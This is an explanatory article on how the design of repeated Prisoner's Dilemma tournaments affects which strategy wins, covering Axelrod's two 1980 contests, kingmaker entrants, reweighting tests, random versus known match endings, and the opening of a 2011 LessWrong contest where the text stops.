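# How tournament design changes which strategies win, from Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma contests to tests of AI agents

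## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and how a tournament turns matches into a ranking

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both players score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier choices, so cooperating now may raise a player's score later. Economists, political scientists, biologists and computer scientists use the repeated game to model how cooperation can last among self-interested players.

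Much of the advice on how to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma well comes from tournaments, in which computer programs play the game against one another and the organiser ranks them by score. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the method famous with two contests published in 1980. Other researchers have since run tournaments with different entrants and rules, and different strategies have won.

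### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the prison story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the story, a prosecutor offers the same deal to two suspects held in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating, since it helps the partner, and confessing counts as defecting.

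Axelrod-Python's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, part of the documentation for an open-source library of strategies, scores each player by subtracting their years in prison from five. If both players stay silent, each serves two years and scores 3. If only one confesses, the confessor serves no time and scores 5, while the other serves five years and scores 0. If both confess, each serves four years and scores 1.

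| Points to the row player | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The four payoffs can be any numbers that meet two conditions. The first is T > R > P > S. Because T exceeds R and P exceeds S, defecting earns more in a single round, whatever the other player does. But because R exceeds P, two players who both defect each earn less than if they had both cooperated. The second condition, 2R > T + S, matters only when the game repeats. Without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating throughout. At the standard values, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, while steady cooperation earns 3.

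*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) also rules out several easy ways of escaping the dilemma. The players cannot make binding promises, leave the match, change each other's payoffs or learn how the opponent has treated anyone else. They can base their choices only on the history of the match so far.

### Strategies, and why none is best against everyone

A strategy is a rule that specifies which move to play, or the probability of each move, after any history of moves. Always Cooperate and Always Defect ignore the opponent's moves. Random cooperates with probability one half in every round. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Grim Trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the match.

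An opening move and four probabilities fully describe any strategy that depends only on the previous round. Prentner (2020), in *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome in this order: both players cooperated; the player cooperated and the opponent defected; the player defected and the opponent cooperated; both defected. Tit for Tat is then (1, 0, 1, 0), Always Defect is (0, 0, 0, 0), and Grim Trigger is (1, 0, 0, 0). Grim Trigger differs from Tit for Tat only after a round in which the player defected and the opponent cooperated, when Tit for Tat returns to cooperation and Grim Trigger keeps defecting.

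Axelrod proved that no strategy is best against every opponent, provided the players are likely enough to meet again. The best reply to Always Defect is to defect in every round, since no move will change what it does. Against Grim Trigger, a player who always defects earns T once and P ever after, while a player who always cooperates earns R every time. If w is the probability that the match continues after each round, constant defection earns T + wP/(1 − w) on average and constant cooperation earns R/(1 − w). Cooperation earns more whenever w exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half at the standard payoffs. The best first move is then to defect against Always Defect but cooperate against Grim Trigger, and no strategy can do both because it has to make its first move before seeing how the opponent plays.

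Axelrod contrasted the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with chess, where a player can safely assume the opponent will make the most damaging reply, because one side's gain is the other's loss. A player who assumes this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma expects the other to defect and defects in response, so both miss the 3 points a round that each could have earned by cooperating.

### From matches to a ranking

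A tournament replaces the single opponent with an average over many. In a round-robin, every entrant plays every other and the organiser totals or averages the points. Axelrod's round-robins also paired each entrant with a copy of itself. The field is the set of entrants, together with the share that each strategy makes up. Write V(A|B) for the points that strategy A earns in a match against strategy B, and x(B) for B's share of the field. The score that decides the ranking is

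score of A = Σ x(B) × V(A|B), summed over every strategy B in the field.

V(A|B) depends on the two strategies and the rules of the match, while the shares depend on which strategies entered. A strategy's rank therefore depends on the field as well as on how it plays, and a change in the shares can reorder the entrants even if none of them plays differently.

The five strategies above are simple enough that we can work out their scores by hand. They earn the following points in matches of 200 rounds, with averages given for matches involving Random.

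| Points earned by the row strategy | vs Tit for Tat | vs Always Cooperate | vs Always Defect | vs Grim Trigger | vs Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 600 | 600 | 199 | 600 | 449 |
| Always Cooperate | 600 | 600 | 0 | 600 | 300 |
| Always Defect | 204 | 1,000 | 200 | 204 | 600 |
| Grim Trigger | 600 | 600 | 199 | 600 | 597 |
| Random | 452 | 800 | 100 | 107 | 450 |

In a field of one Tit for Tat, one Always Cooperate and one Always Defect, where each also plays a copy of itself, Always Defect wins with an average of (204 + 1,000 + 200)/3, or 468 points per match. Tit for Tat averages (600 + 600 + 199)/3, or 466.3, and Always Cooperate averages 400.

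Adding a second Tit for Tat changes the ranking, even though every strategy plays as before. Each copy of Tit for Tat averages (600 + 600 + 600 + 199)/4, or 499.75. Always Cooperate averages 450, and Always Defect drops to last place with 402. Always Defect gets most of its points from the 1,000 it scores against Always Cooperate, and that match is now one of four in its average instead of one of three.

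Subtracting the Always Defect row of the table from the Tit for Tat row shows exactly when Tit for Tat finishes ahead. Among these three strategies, it does so when 396 times its own share exceeds the share of Always Defect plus 400 times the share of Always Cooperate. Roughly, Tit for Tat needs to outnumber Always Cooperate. If all five strategies in the table enter once, Grim Trigger wins with 519 points to Tit for Tat's 490. Its entire lead comes from matches against Random, where Grim Trigger soon defects for good while Tit for Tat keeps returning to cooperation.

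Always Defect beats Tit for Tat by 204 to 199 whenever the two meet, including in the tournament where it comes last. As Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent within a match. It defects only after the opponent has defected, so it never collects the 5-point payoff more often than the opponent does. It wins tournaments through high-scoring draws and narrow defeats, while its rivals do badly against one another. Rapoport and colleagues object to choosing a winner this way because a player's rank then depends partly on matches it didn't play.

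Axelrod defended the use of points by arguing that a player should compare its score with what another strategy would have earned against the same opponent, not with the opponent's own score. He also noted that players who care only about outscoring each other are in a zero-sum game, where Always Defect is the only dominant strategy. This is a good reason to count points when the payoffs represent what the players want, but the ranking still depends on which strategies enter the tournament.

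The payoff values also affect which strategy wins. Scores in the first field were so close only because T + P happens to equal 2R at the standard values. If T is lowered from 5 to 4, which still satisfies both conditions, Always Defect falls from 468 to 401, while Tit for Tat stays at 466.3 and wins. Payoffs also affect how people play. Rapoport and colleagues cite experiments by Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah in which cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4% across seven versions of the game.

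Whether each entrant also plays its own copy can decide who wins a small tournament. Without those matches, Always Defect wins the three-entrant field by 602 to 399.5 and the four-entrant field by 469.3 to 466.3. The rule matters much less in a large field, where the copy is one opponent among dozens. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran Axelrod's 63-entrant second tournament with and without those matches, and Tit for Tat came first both times.

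Kretz (2011), in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma...*, avoided hand-picking the field by entering every strategy in whole classes of deterministic rules. The smallest interesting class contains the eight rules that react only to the opponent's last move. Always Defect scored highest among the eight under all 17 sets of payoffs that Kretz tried. The mix of rules favored Always Defect, because only two of the eight, Tit for Tat and a version that opens with a defection, answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Four ignore the opponent, and two do the reverse of what the opponent last did, so they reward defection.

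Kretz then removed every strategy with a below-average score, rescored the survivors, and repeated the process. Tit for Tat won this elimination contest under eight of the 17 sets of payoffs, but not under the standard set. When Kretz left out matches between copies of the same strategy, it never won outright. So even a complete field is a particular mix of strategies, and most of the strategies in this one are easy to exploit.

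### What an agent does and where it comes

Tournament reports often conflate how an agent behaves with where it ranks. Prentner's four probabilities describe an agent's behavior without reference to any field of competitors. *The parametrized probabilistic finite-state transducer probe game player fingerprint model* (2014) offers a richer description of the same kind. A "fingerprint" gives the probabilities of the four possible pairs of moves when a strategy plays each of a continuous range of probe opponents. Two strategies can have different fingerprints without either being better.

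A ranking can hide such differences. Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger tie in any field where the only other strategies are Always Cooperate and Always Defect, because no opponent there ever defects and then cooperates again. The final table alone would not show that Tit for Tat forgives and Grim Trigger does not.

Some figures that seem to describe a strategy's own behaviour also depend on its opponents. Tit for Tat cooperates in all 200 rounds against Always Cooperate but in only one against Always Defect. Its overall cooperation rate is 67% in the three-entrant field above and 75% in the four-entrant field, even though its rule is the same in both.

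Researchers can judge more generally which strategy wins by averaging results over many fields of entrants. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) reports 45,686 simulated tournaments and gives each strategy a normalised rank in every one it entered, from 0 for first place to 1 for last. A strategy's average rank depends far less on any single opponent, but it still depends on the tournament rules and on the collection of strategies from which the researchers drew the fields.

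### The choices an organiser makes

Rapoport and colleagues separate three decisions in the design of any tournament, namely its format, its criterion for success and its contestants, and they treat the payoff values as a further choice. Tournaments since 1980 have varied enough to justify a finer list:

1. The composition of the field sets the weights in the score formula, whether the organiser picks the entrants or takes whoever applies.
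2. Entry rules settle whether one person may submit several programs and whether those programs may help one another.
3. Match length may be a fixed number that the players know, which gives them a reason to defect near the end, or it may depend on chance.
4. Noise, a small probability that a player's intended move is flipped, can produce defections that neither player chose.
5. Payoff values may be any numbers that meet the two conditions, and they set the price of a broken agreement.
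6. The winning criterion may be total points, matches won or survival through a series of stages.
7. The field may stay fixed, or successful entrants may gain copies from one generation to the next, so that the weights themselves change as the tournament runs.

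## 1980: Axelrod's two tournaments and the entrants that decided them

Axelrod held a tournament because he found little useful advice in earlier research on how to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma well. Most experimental subjects were new to the game, and theorists often studied variants designed to remove the dilemma. He wanted players who understood the game to compete against each other.

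### Fourteen experts and Random

For the first tournament, Axelrod invited game theorists, most of whom had published on game theory or the Prisoner's Dilemma. He received 14 programs from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and he added Random as a fifteenth. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with the standard payoffs and no noise. Axelrod ran the round-robin five times and ranked the programs by their average points per match.

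Axelrod had sent most of the entrants a description of a preliminary tournament in which Tit for Tat came second, and of a variant in which it came first. Many of them tried to improve on it. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat itself, the simplest program in the contest, and won with 504.5 points per match. A program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500.4. For comparison, two players who always cooperate would each score 600.

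The top eight programs were all nice, meaning they never defected first, except perhaps in the last couple of rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the other seven, by James Graaskamp, averaged 401. Each nice program played eight of its 15 matches against nice programs, counting its own copy, and scored close to 600 points in each of those eight.

Axelrod used a program by Johann Joss to show why defecting first hurt a program's score so much. Joss's program played Tit for Tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after the opponent had cooperated. In one match against Tit for Tat, both sides cooperated until Joss's program defected in round 6. Tit for Tat defected in reply in round 7, Joss's program copied that defection in round 8, and the two kept taking turns defecting. In round 25, Joss's program made another unprovoked defection when it was Tit for Tat's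 turn to defect, and both programs defected in every round from then on. Joss's program won the match by 241 points to 236, but both scores were very low.

Three programs that nobody entered would have outscored Tit for Tat in this tournament. One was Tit for Two Tats, which Axelrod had sent to every contestant as a sample entry. It defects only after the opponent has defected twice in a row, and would have averaged 532 points. Look Ahead, the winner of the preliminary tournament, used techniques from chess programs and would have averaged 520. The third was a version of Leslie Downing's program with different starting assumptions, which would have averaged 542. Downing's actual entry placed tenth but had a large effect on which program won.

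### The two kingmakers

The eight nice programs earned almost the same total from their matches with one another, between 4,789 and 4,794 points each. Their order therefore depended on how they did against the other seven programs. Axelrod found that two of those seven, Graaskamp's and Downing's, largely settled it, and he called them kingmakers. Rapoport and colleagues reprinted his full table of pair scores, which shows how large their influence was. (Amnon Rapoport, the first author of that critique, was also a contestant: the program he wrote with William Stein came sixth.)

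| Points earned by each nice program | vs Graaskamp | vs Downing | vs the other five, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 597 | 597 | 1,584 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 310 | 601 | 1,803 |
| Nydegger | 433 | 158 | 1,907 |
| Grofman | 376 | 309 | 1,763 |
| Shubik | 348 | 271 | 1,802 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 319 | 200 | 1,853 |
| Friedman | 307 | 207 | 1,798 |
| Davis | 307 | 194 | 1,786 |

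Tit for Tat and Graaskamp's program cooperated on almost every move when they played each other, and each earned 597 points. No other nice program scored more than 433 against Graaskamp's. Against Downing's program, Tit for Tat and Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry each earned about 600, while the other six nice programs earned between 158 and 309. Tit for Tat had the lowest total of the eight against the remaining five opponents.

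Downing's program was designed to detect whether its opponent was responding to its moves. It kept running estimates of p, the probability that the opponent cooperates after the program cooperates, and q, the probability that the opponent cooperates after the program defects. At the standard payoffs, the expected score per round is 3p for steady cooperation and 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, for steady defection. The program started with both probabilities at one half, which gave expected scores of 1.5 for cooperation and 3 for defection, so it always defected in the first two rounds.

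The rest of the match depended on how the opponent reacted. Tit for Tat's copying pushes p towards 1 and q towards 0. The expected score is then 3 points for cooperating and only 1 for defecting, so Downing's program settled into cooperating. Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry had the same effect on it. The other nice programs reacted to the opening defections in ways that made cooperation look less worthwhile, and their matches deteriorated. Rudy Nydegger's program scored only 158 points, fewer than the 200 it would have scored from 200 rounds of mutual defection, while Downing's program scored 398 in the same match.

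### The first tournament without them

A program's score against one opponent does not depend on who else enters, so we can work out how the tournament would have ended without a given entrant by removing it from the published table and averaging the remaining scores again. The averages of the table's rows match Axelrod's published averages to within one point.

| Average points per match | All 15 programs | Without Graaskamp | Without Downing | Without both |
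|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | **504.5** | 497.9 | 497.9 | 490.3 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.5 | **514.1** | 493.3 | 507.4 |
| Nydegger | 485.9 | 489.6 | **509.3** | **515.2** |
| Grofman | 482.5 | 490.1 | 494.9 | 504.0 |
| Shubik | 480.7 | 490.2 | 495.7 | 507.1 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 477.7 | 489.1 | 497.6 | 511.3 |
| Friedman | 473.5 | 485.4 | 492.5 | 506.8 |
| Davis | 471.8 | 483.6 | 491.6 | 505.8 |

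Without Graaskamp's program, Tideman and Chieruzzi win by an average of 16 points per match. Without Downing's, Nydegger wins by an average of 11. Without either, Nydegger wins and Tit for Tat comes last of the eight nice programs, an average of 25 points per match behind. Tit for Tat keeps first place if we remove any other single opponent. Its total lead over Tideman and Chieruzzi across all 15 matches was only 61 points, and it scored 287 more points than they did against Graaskamp's program.

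Nice programs keep a large lead after these removals. With both kingmakers gone, the lowest nice program scores 490 points, while the best of the programs that defect first, Gordon Tullock's, scores 311. But the field still contains eight nice programs, which score nearly 600 points in each match against one another. Axelrod acknowledged that the nice programs did well partly because there were enough of them to raise one another's averages.

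The case for forgiveness is much weaker. Axelrod contrasted Tit for Tat with James Friedman's entry, Grim Trigger, which he described as the lowest-scoring nice program, although his table puts Morton Davis's entry slightly below it. With both kingmakers removed, Friedman's program beats Tit for Tat by more than 16 points. Most of the difference comes from Random, against which Friedman's program earned 598 points and Tit for Tat 441. Tit for Tat also had the lowest score of the eight nice programs against an entry whose author withheld their name. Returning to cooperation raised a program's score against opponents that could learn to cooperate in return, and the field happened to include two of them.

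### A second field that had read the results

Axelrod agreed that a single tournament could not settle the matter, so he organised a second. He invited the first entrants back and advertised in journals for users of small computers. He received 62 programs from six countries, and the contestants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. Adding Random brought the field to 63. Matches now ended at random instead of after a known 200 rounds. They averaged 151 rounds, so two players who always cooperated would each score an average of 453 points.

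All the entrants in the second tournament received a detailed analysis of the first, including the three programs that would have won it, and knew the others had received it too. Anyone could submit Tit for Tat, but only Anatol Rapoport did. It won again, with 434.7 points per match to 433.9 for a program by Danny Champion. That lead was about 54 points across 63 opponents, so one opponent could have reversed it. Chance could have too, since Tit for Tat came first in only about 63% of the 25,000 reruns by Knight and colleagues.

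The analysis of the first contest changed what people submitted to the second. Axelrod (1980) noted in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that entrants could build the lessons of the first contest into their designs. Many concluded that a program benefits from being nice and forgiving, and 39 of the 62 programs were nice. Others reasoned that if many programs were going to be nice and forgiving, a program could gain by taking advantage of them.

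Tester, by David Gladstein, was one of the programs built on the second lesson. It defects in the first round to test the opponent's response. If the opponent ever defects, Tester cooperates once and then plays Tit for Tat for the rest of the game. If the opponent does not retaliate, Tester cooperates in rounds two and three and then defects every other round. Tit for Two Tats never retaliates, because Tester never defects twice in a row, and so earns 3 points in about half the rounds and nothing in the rest.

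The biologist John Maynard Smith entered Tit for Two Tats in the second tournament. It would have won the first by a wide margin, but it came 24th in the second. It earned about 227 points against Tester. Tit for Tat earned 452 against the same opponent because it defected in round two, and Tester then apologized by cooperating.

The improved version of Downing's program fared even worse. Downing and Stanley Quayle each submitted it, finishing 40th and 38th, and eleven-year-old Steve Newman entered a slightly modified version that finished 42nd. Each program earned about 227 points against Tester. All three were initially set to treat opponents as responsive, which would have worked well against the first tournament's entrants. When Tester cooperated just over half the time, the programs calculated that they should keep cooperating. Defecting immediately would have stopped Tester from exploiting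 them.

Craig Feathers's Tranquilizer exploited forgiving programs more slowly. It usually cooperated for the first dozen or two dozen rounds and then tried an unprovoked defection. If the opponent did not retaliate, Tranquilizer defected more often. As long as it was averaging at least 2.25 points per round, though, it never defected twice in a row or in more than a quarter of rounds.

The exploiters also did poorly. Tranquilizer came 27th and Tester 46th, because other programs punished them often enough that in many matches they scored less than they would have by cooperating steadily. They mainly lowered the scores of the more forgiving programs. Tit for Tat lost little to either exploiter, earning 446 points against Tranquilizer, and finished ahead of both the exploiters and the programs that forgave too much.

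Informing the entrants also made the field more cooperative. Leaving out Random, the average score rose from 2.10 points a round in the first tournament to 2.60 in the second. Knight and colleagues attribute this cooperation to the many entrants who designed programs to resemble Tit for Tat or to work well with it. Axelrod also thought that Tit for Tat might have benefited because entrants expected it. The only way to do well against Tit for Tat is to cooperate with it, and a program that does so raises Tit for Tat's score as well as its own.

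The second win is therefore not an independent repeat of the first, because the first result helped shape the field of programs entered in the second tournament. Still, the publicity also gave 62 entrants the chance to find something better, and none did. The second tournament is good evidence that Tit for Tat is hard to beat when people know about it and prepare for it, but weaker evidence of how it would do among programs written by people who had never heard of it.

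### Axelrod's advice

Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning it never defects first. It is retaliatory, so opponents gain little from continuing to defect. It is forgiving, so cooperation can resume after a defection. And it is clear, so opponents can work out that cooperating is their best response.

1. Don't be envious of the opponent's score. Axelrod had watched pairs of his students play for imaginary dollars, and sooner or later one of them would defect to get ahead of the other.
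2. Don't be the first to defect. In the second tournament, 14 of the top 15 programs were nice and 14 of the bottom 15 were not. The correlation between being nice and scoring well was 0.58.
3. Reciprocate both cooperation and defection. Answering one defection with more than one risks escalation, and answering with less risks exploitation.
4. Don't be too clever. Programs that tried to maximise their own score often misread their opponents, or forgot that the opponents were adapting to them. Some used such complicated random rules that they looked unresponsive, which gave opponents no reason to cooperate.

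The two tournaments support the second suggestion most strongly, though Axelrod limited it to players who are likely to meet again and can expect someone to return their cooperation.

Axelrod also qualified the third suggestion, saying that the right amount of forgiveness depends on whether the main danger in a field is endless retaliation or exploitation. Tit for Two Tats avoids endless retaliation but is open to exploitation. It would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second, which shows how much that weakness can matter. Axelrod still thought that answering defections roughly one for one would work well in a wide range of settings.

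The warning against cleverness is harder to defend. Look Ahead and the improved Downing program were more sophisticated than Tit for Tat, and both would have beaten it in the first tournament. In the second tournament, longer programs did no worse on average than shorter ones. The clever programs that people submitted failed to beat Tit for Tat partly because of the opponents they met.

### Five representatives and six reweighted tournaments

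Axelrod took the objection about the field seriously and tried to measure how much the second result depended on it. He used stepwise regression, a statistical method that picks out the most useful predictors one at a time, to look for a few opponents whose results could stand in for all 63. Five were enough. Writing S with a number for a program's score against the entrant that finished in that place, his formula was:

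predicted score = 120.0 + 0.202 × S6 + 0.198 × S30 + 0.110 × S35 + 0.072 × S46 + 0.086 × S27

Graaskamp, now working with Ken Katzen, wrote the sixth-placed program. Jonathan Pinkley's Revised State Transition, which placed 30th, estimated how the opponent responded to each possible outcome of the previous round and chose its moves accordingly. Robert Adams wrote the 35th-placed program, and the other two were Tester and Tranquilizer. The first three of these five were nice.

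The predicted scores correlated with the actual ones at r = 0.979, so results against five opponents accounted for 96% of the variation in overall scores (0.979² ≈ 0.96). Knight and colleagues mistakenly report 0.979 as R squared, though their own refit produced an R squared of 0.957.

Tit for Tat earned 453, 453, 453, 452 and 446 points against the five, at or close to the value of full cooperation. Axelrod attributed its victory to these consistently good scores. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top 15 that was not nice, did worse than Tit for Tat against all five. The gap was largest against Revised State Transition, which kept cooperating after some of Harrington's defections and then stopped.

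Axelrod next treated each representative as having a "constituency", the part of the field whose effect on scores it captured, and tested what would happen if one constituency were five times as large. He multiplied each program's score against the representative by four times the representative's coefficient, then added the result to the program's original score. For example, enlarging the constituency of Graaskamp and Katzen's program adds 0.808 × 453 points to Tit for Tat's score. The sixth test did the same with the residual, the part of each score that the formula left unexplained.

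Tit for Tat came first in five of these six hypothetical tournaments and second in the other. Axelrod reported the places but not the margins, which we can calculate from his published scores.

| Part of the field made five times as large | Tit for Tat's place | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Graaskamp and Katzen | 1st | 0.9 ahead of Champion |
| Revised State Transition | 2nd | about 22 behind Leyland |
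| Robert Adams | 1st | 0.9 ahead of Champion |
| Tester | 1st | 3.0 ahead of Otto Borufsen |
| Tranquilizer | 1st | 1.5 ahead of Champion |
| Residual | 1st | about 0.5 ahead of Champion |

The exception was a win for Robert Leyland's program, which had come 49th in the real tournament. It began by cooperating and then tested how much it could get away with. It earned 90 points more than Tit for Tat against Revised State Transition, which was slow to adjust after the cooperative start. (Pinkley's program also contained an error, so it did not always play as he intended.)

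These tests suggest that the original results were broadly robust, because programs that had done well tended to do well again. Scores in the five tournaments that enlarged a representative's constituency correlated with the original scores at between 0.90 and 0.96, and the correlation was 0.82 when Axelrod enlarged the residual. Tit for Tat never finished below second place.

They are a weaker test of whether Tit for Tat was the best of the nice programs. Every nice program earned exactly 453 points against each of the three nice representatives, so enlarging those constituencies adds the same amount to every nice program's score and cannot change their order. Two of Tit for Tat's five wins therefore just repeat its original lead of 0.9 points over Champion's program. Only the tests that enlarged Tester, Tranquilizer and the residual could have put another nice program ahead of it.

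The regression is also too coarse to explain who came first. Scores in the second tournament ranged from 220 to 435, and the formula predicts most of them to within about 10 points, but less than a point separated the top two. By the formula, Richard Hufford's program, which finished 16th, should have outscored Tit for Tat by nearly 2 points. Tit for Tat and Champion's program each scored about 13 points more than the formula predicts. Axelrod noticed that the top programs tended to do better than predicted, so part of their success came from matches that the five representatives did not capture.

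In these six tests Axelrod only made parts of the field larger. We can also make it smaller, much as the deletion calculation did for the first tournament, by subtracting a constituency from the original scores. Removing Tester's constituency leaves Tit for Tat and Champion's program tied to within rounding error, but Tit for Tat keeps its lead if we remove any one of the other four instead.

More fundamentally, reweighting can only change how much each entered program counts. Axelrod's simulation of successful programs multiplying over many generations, which Tit for Tat also won, was likewise limited to programs that somebody had entered. Tit for Two Tats would have won the first tournament if someone had entered it, but no reweighting of the results could have shown that. Nor could reweighting have revealed its weakness against Tester, which nobody had yet written.

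## 1980 to 2011: Known endings, random endings and short matches

Matches in Axelrod's first tournament had a known length of 200 rounds, but in the second he made them end at random. A player who knows which round is last has a reason to defect in it, and the same reasoning can then apply to earlier rounds.

### Backward induction

Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so a player who cares only about points should defect in it. If both players see this, they know they will both defect in the last round whatever they do before it. Cooperating in the next-to-last round then earns nothing later, so both should defect there as well. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Axelrod accepted the conclusion that self-interested players have no incentive to cooperate in a game with a known number of rounds.

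The mathematician John Nash distinguished such games from games of indefinite length when he commented on Flood and Dresher's early work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he made clear that a fixed chance of ending after each round is equivalent to discounting later payoffs at a fixed rate.

Backward induction assumes that each player expects the other to follow the same reasoning, and it works badly against an opponent who doesn't. In a 200-round match against Tit for Tat at the standard payoffs, a player who always defects earns 204 points, while one who cooperates for 199 rounds and then defects earns 602, the highest score possible.

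The known ending had little effect on the first tournament. Some of the nice programs defected in the last couple of rounds, but Axelrod found that this accounted for little of the variation in scores. Some programs in later, much larger tournaments exploited known last rounds more effectively.

### A small chance of stopping

In the second tournament, each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so the continuation probability w was 0.99654. Axelrod chose this figure to give a median length of 200 rounds. The mean is higher, at 1/0.00346 or 289 rounds, because a few matches would run very long. The expected number of rounds left is the same after ten rounds as after 500, so no round is a natural place to start defecting.

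Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance rather than applying the stopping chance during play, and every pair of programs played one game of each length. His 1980 report lists only four of the lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds), but it gives the average as 151, so Knight and colleagues inferred that the fifth was 156. Because every pair played the same lengths, no entrant could gain from a lucky draw. On average, the games were about half as long as the stopping chance implied.

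The economist John Nachbar later objected that Axelrod had therefore run his simulation of multiplying programs on a game with a finite number of rounds. If every possible strategy had been present at the start, the survivors would never cooperate. Binmore, in a review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, agreed that the game was finite but argued that this did not necessarily invalidate the results, because none of the 63 programs tried to exploit the ending. Bruce Linster reran the simulation with an infinitely repeated game and got results close to Axelrod's. Announcing a random ending had protected cooperation by influencing which programs people wrote, even though the actual lengths were fixed.

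### How much future Tit for Tat needs

Suppose that everyone else plays Tit for Tat. Whether a lone player can do better with another strategy depends on w.

Tit for Tat's next move depends only on the other player's last move, so a best reply needs only one move for when Tit for Tat is about to cooperate and one for when it is about to defect. If the player cooperates whenever Tit for Tat is about to cooperate, both sides cooperate throughout. If the player defects instead, Tit for Tat defects in the next round. The player can then keep defecting, which leads to mutual defection for the rest of the match, or cooperate once to restore Tit for Tat's cooperation and then defect again. The only deviations to check are therefore always defecting and alternating between defection and cooperation.

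Always defecting earns the same against Tit for Tat as against Grim Trigger, so cooperating throughout again does at least as well when w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Alternating earns T + wS + w²T + w³S + … = (T + wS)/(1 − w²), while cooperating throughout earns R/(1 − w). Cooperating therefore does at least as well as alternating when (1 + w)R ≥ T + wS, or w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Tit for Tat is a best reply to itself when w meets both bounds. At the standard payoffs the bounds are 1/2 and 2/3, so w must be at least 2/3, and matches must average at least three rounds.

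| w | Average rounds | Cooperate throughout | Alternate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 5.21 | **5.25** |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 5.00 | **5.95** | 5.67 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.50 | **7.81** | 6.50 |
| 2/3 | 3 | **9.00** | **9.00** | 7.00 |
| 0.9 | 10 | **30.0** | 26.3 | 14.0 |
| 0.99654 | 289 | **867** | 724 | 293 |

Alternating is the best reply to Tit for Tat whenever w is between 1/4 and 2/3. It works because Tit for Tat forgives a defection once the other player cooperates again. Grim Trigger never returns to cooperation, so an alternating player can exploit it only once. Grim Trigger is also a best reply to itself when w is at least 1/2, so when w is between 1/2 and 2/3, a population of Grim Trigger players can sustain cooperation but one of Tit for Tat players cannot.

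Alternating is the greater threat, with the higher bound, when T + S exceeds R + P, as it does at the standard values. Lowering T from 5 to 4 reduces both bounds to 1/3.

Axelrod illustrated the importance of w with the example of manufacturers close to bankruptcy. Even their best customers start refusing to pay, complaining of defects or late deliveries, because they no longer expect to do business with the manufacturer. But a high w does not guarantee cooperation. Always Defect is a best reply to itself at every value of w, so a lone cooperator gains nothing in a population that always defects. Researchers have since run tournaments among language models with different probabilities that a match ends after each round.

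### Match length in a small field

Match length can also decide who wins a tournament. In a tournament with only Tit for Tat and Always Defect, each strategy might play n rounds against the other and n rounds against a copy of itself. Tit for Tat then earns 3n points against its copy and n − 1 against Always Defect, a total of 4n − 1. Always Defect earns n against its copy and n + 4 against Tit for Tat, a total of 2n + 4.

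| Rounds per match | Tit for Tat | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | **6** |
| 2 | 7 | **8** |
| 3 | **11** | 10 |
| 10 | **39** | 24 |
| 200 | **799** | 404 |

Always Defect wins if matches last one or two rounds, and Tit for Tat wins if they last three or more. Always Defect gains the same five points from the opening round however long the match lasts, while each extra round adds two more points to Tit for Tat's total than to Always Defect's.

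With a random ending, only the average match length matters in this tournament, because both totals rise by a constant amount per round. Tit for Tat has the higher expected total when matches average more than 2.5 rounds, which means a w above 0.6. To be a best reply to itself, it needs a w of at least 2/3. At w = 0.65, Tit for Tat would therefore be the expected winner, but a player who faced only Tit for Tat would do better by alternating between defection and cooperation.

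Longer matches don't help Tit for Tat in every field. If Always Cooperate joins Tit for Tat and Always Defect, Tit for Tat earns 7n − 1 points over n rounds and Always Defect earns 7n + 4, so Always Defect wins by five points at any match length. If a second Tit for Tat also enters, each copy earns 10n − 1 and Always Defect earns 8n + 8, so Tit for Tat wins when matches last at least five rounds.

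### The LessWrong contest

In 2011, a member of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, ran a contest with a known ending. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma as a Game Theory Laboratory*, set matches at 100 rounds and let programs see the current round number. The payoffs were T = 7, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. The organiser fixed the length so that entrants would have to work out when to start defecting.

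The 25 entries contained 21 distinct strategies, and the organiser added Random. Identical entries counted once, so the four people who submitted Always Defect contributed one competitor. Nobody submitted plain Tit for Tat, but one entry differed from it only in having about a one in two million chance of cooperating regardless of the opponent's last move.

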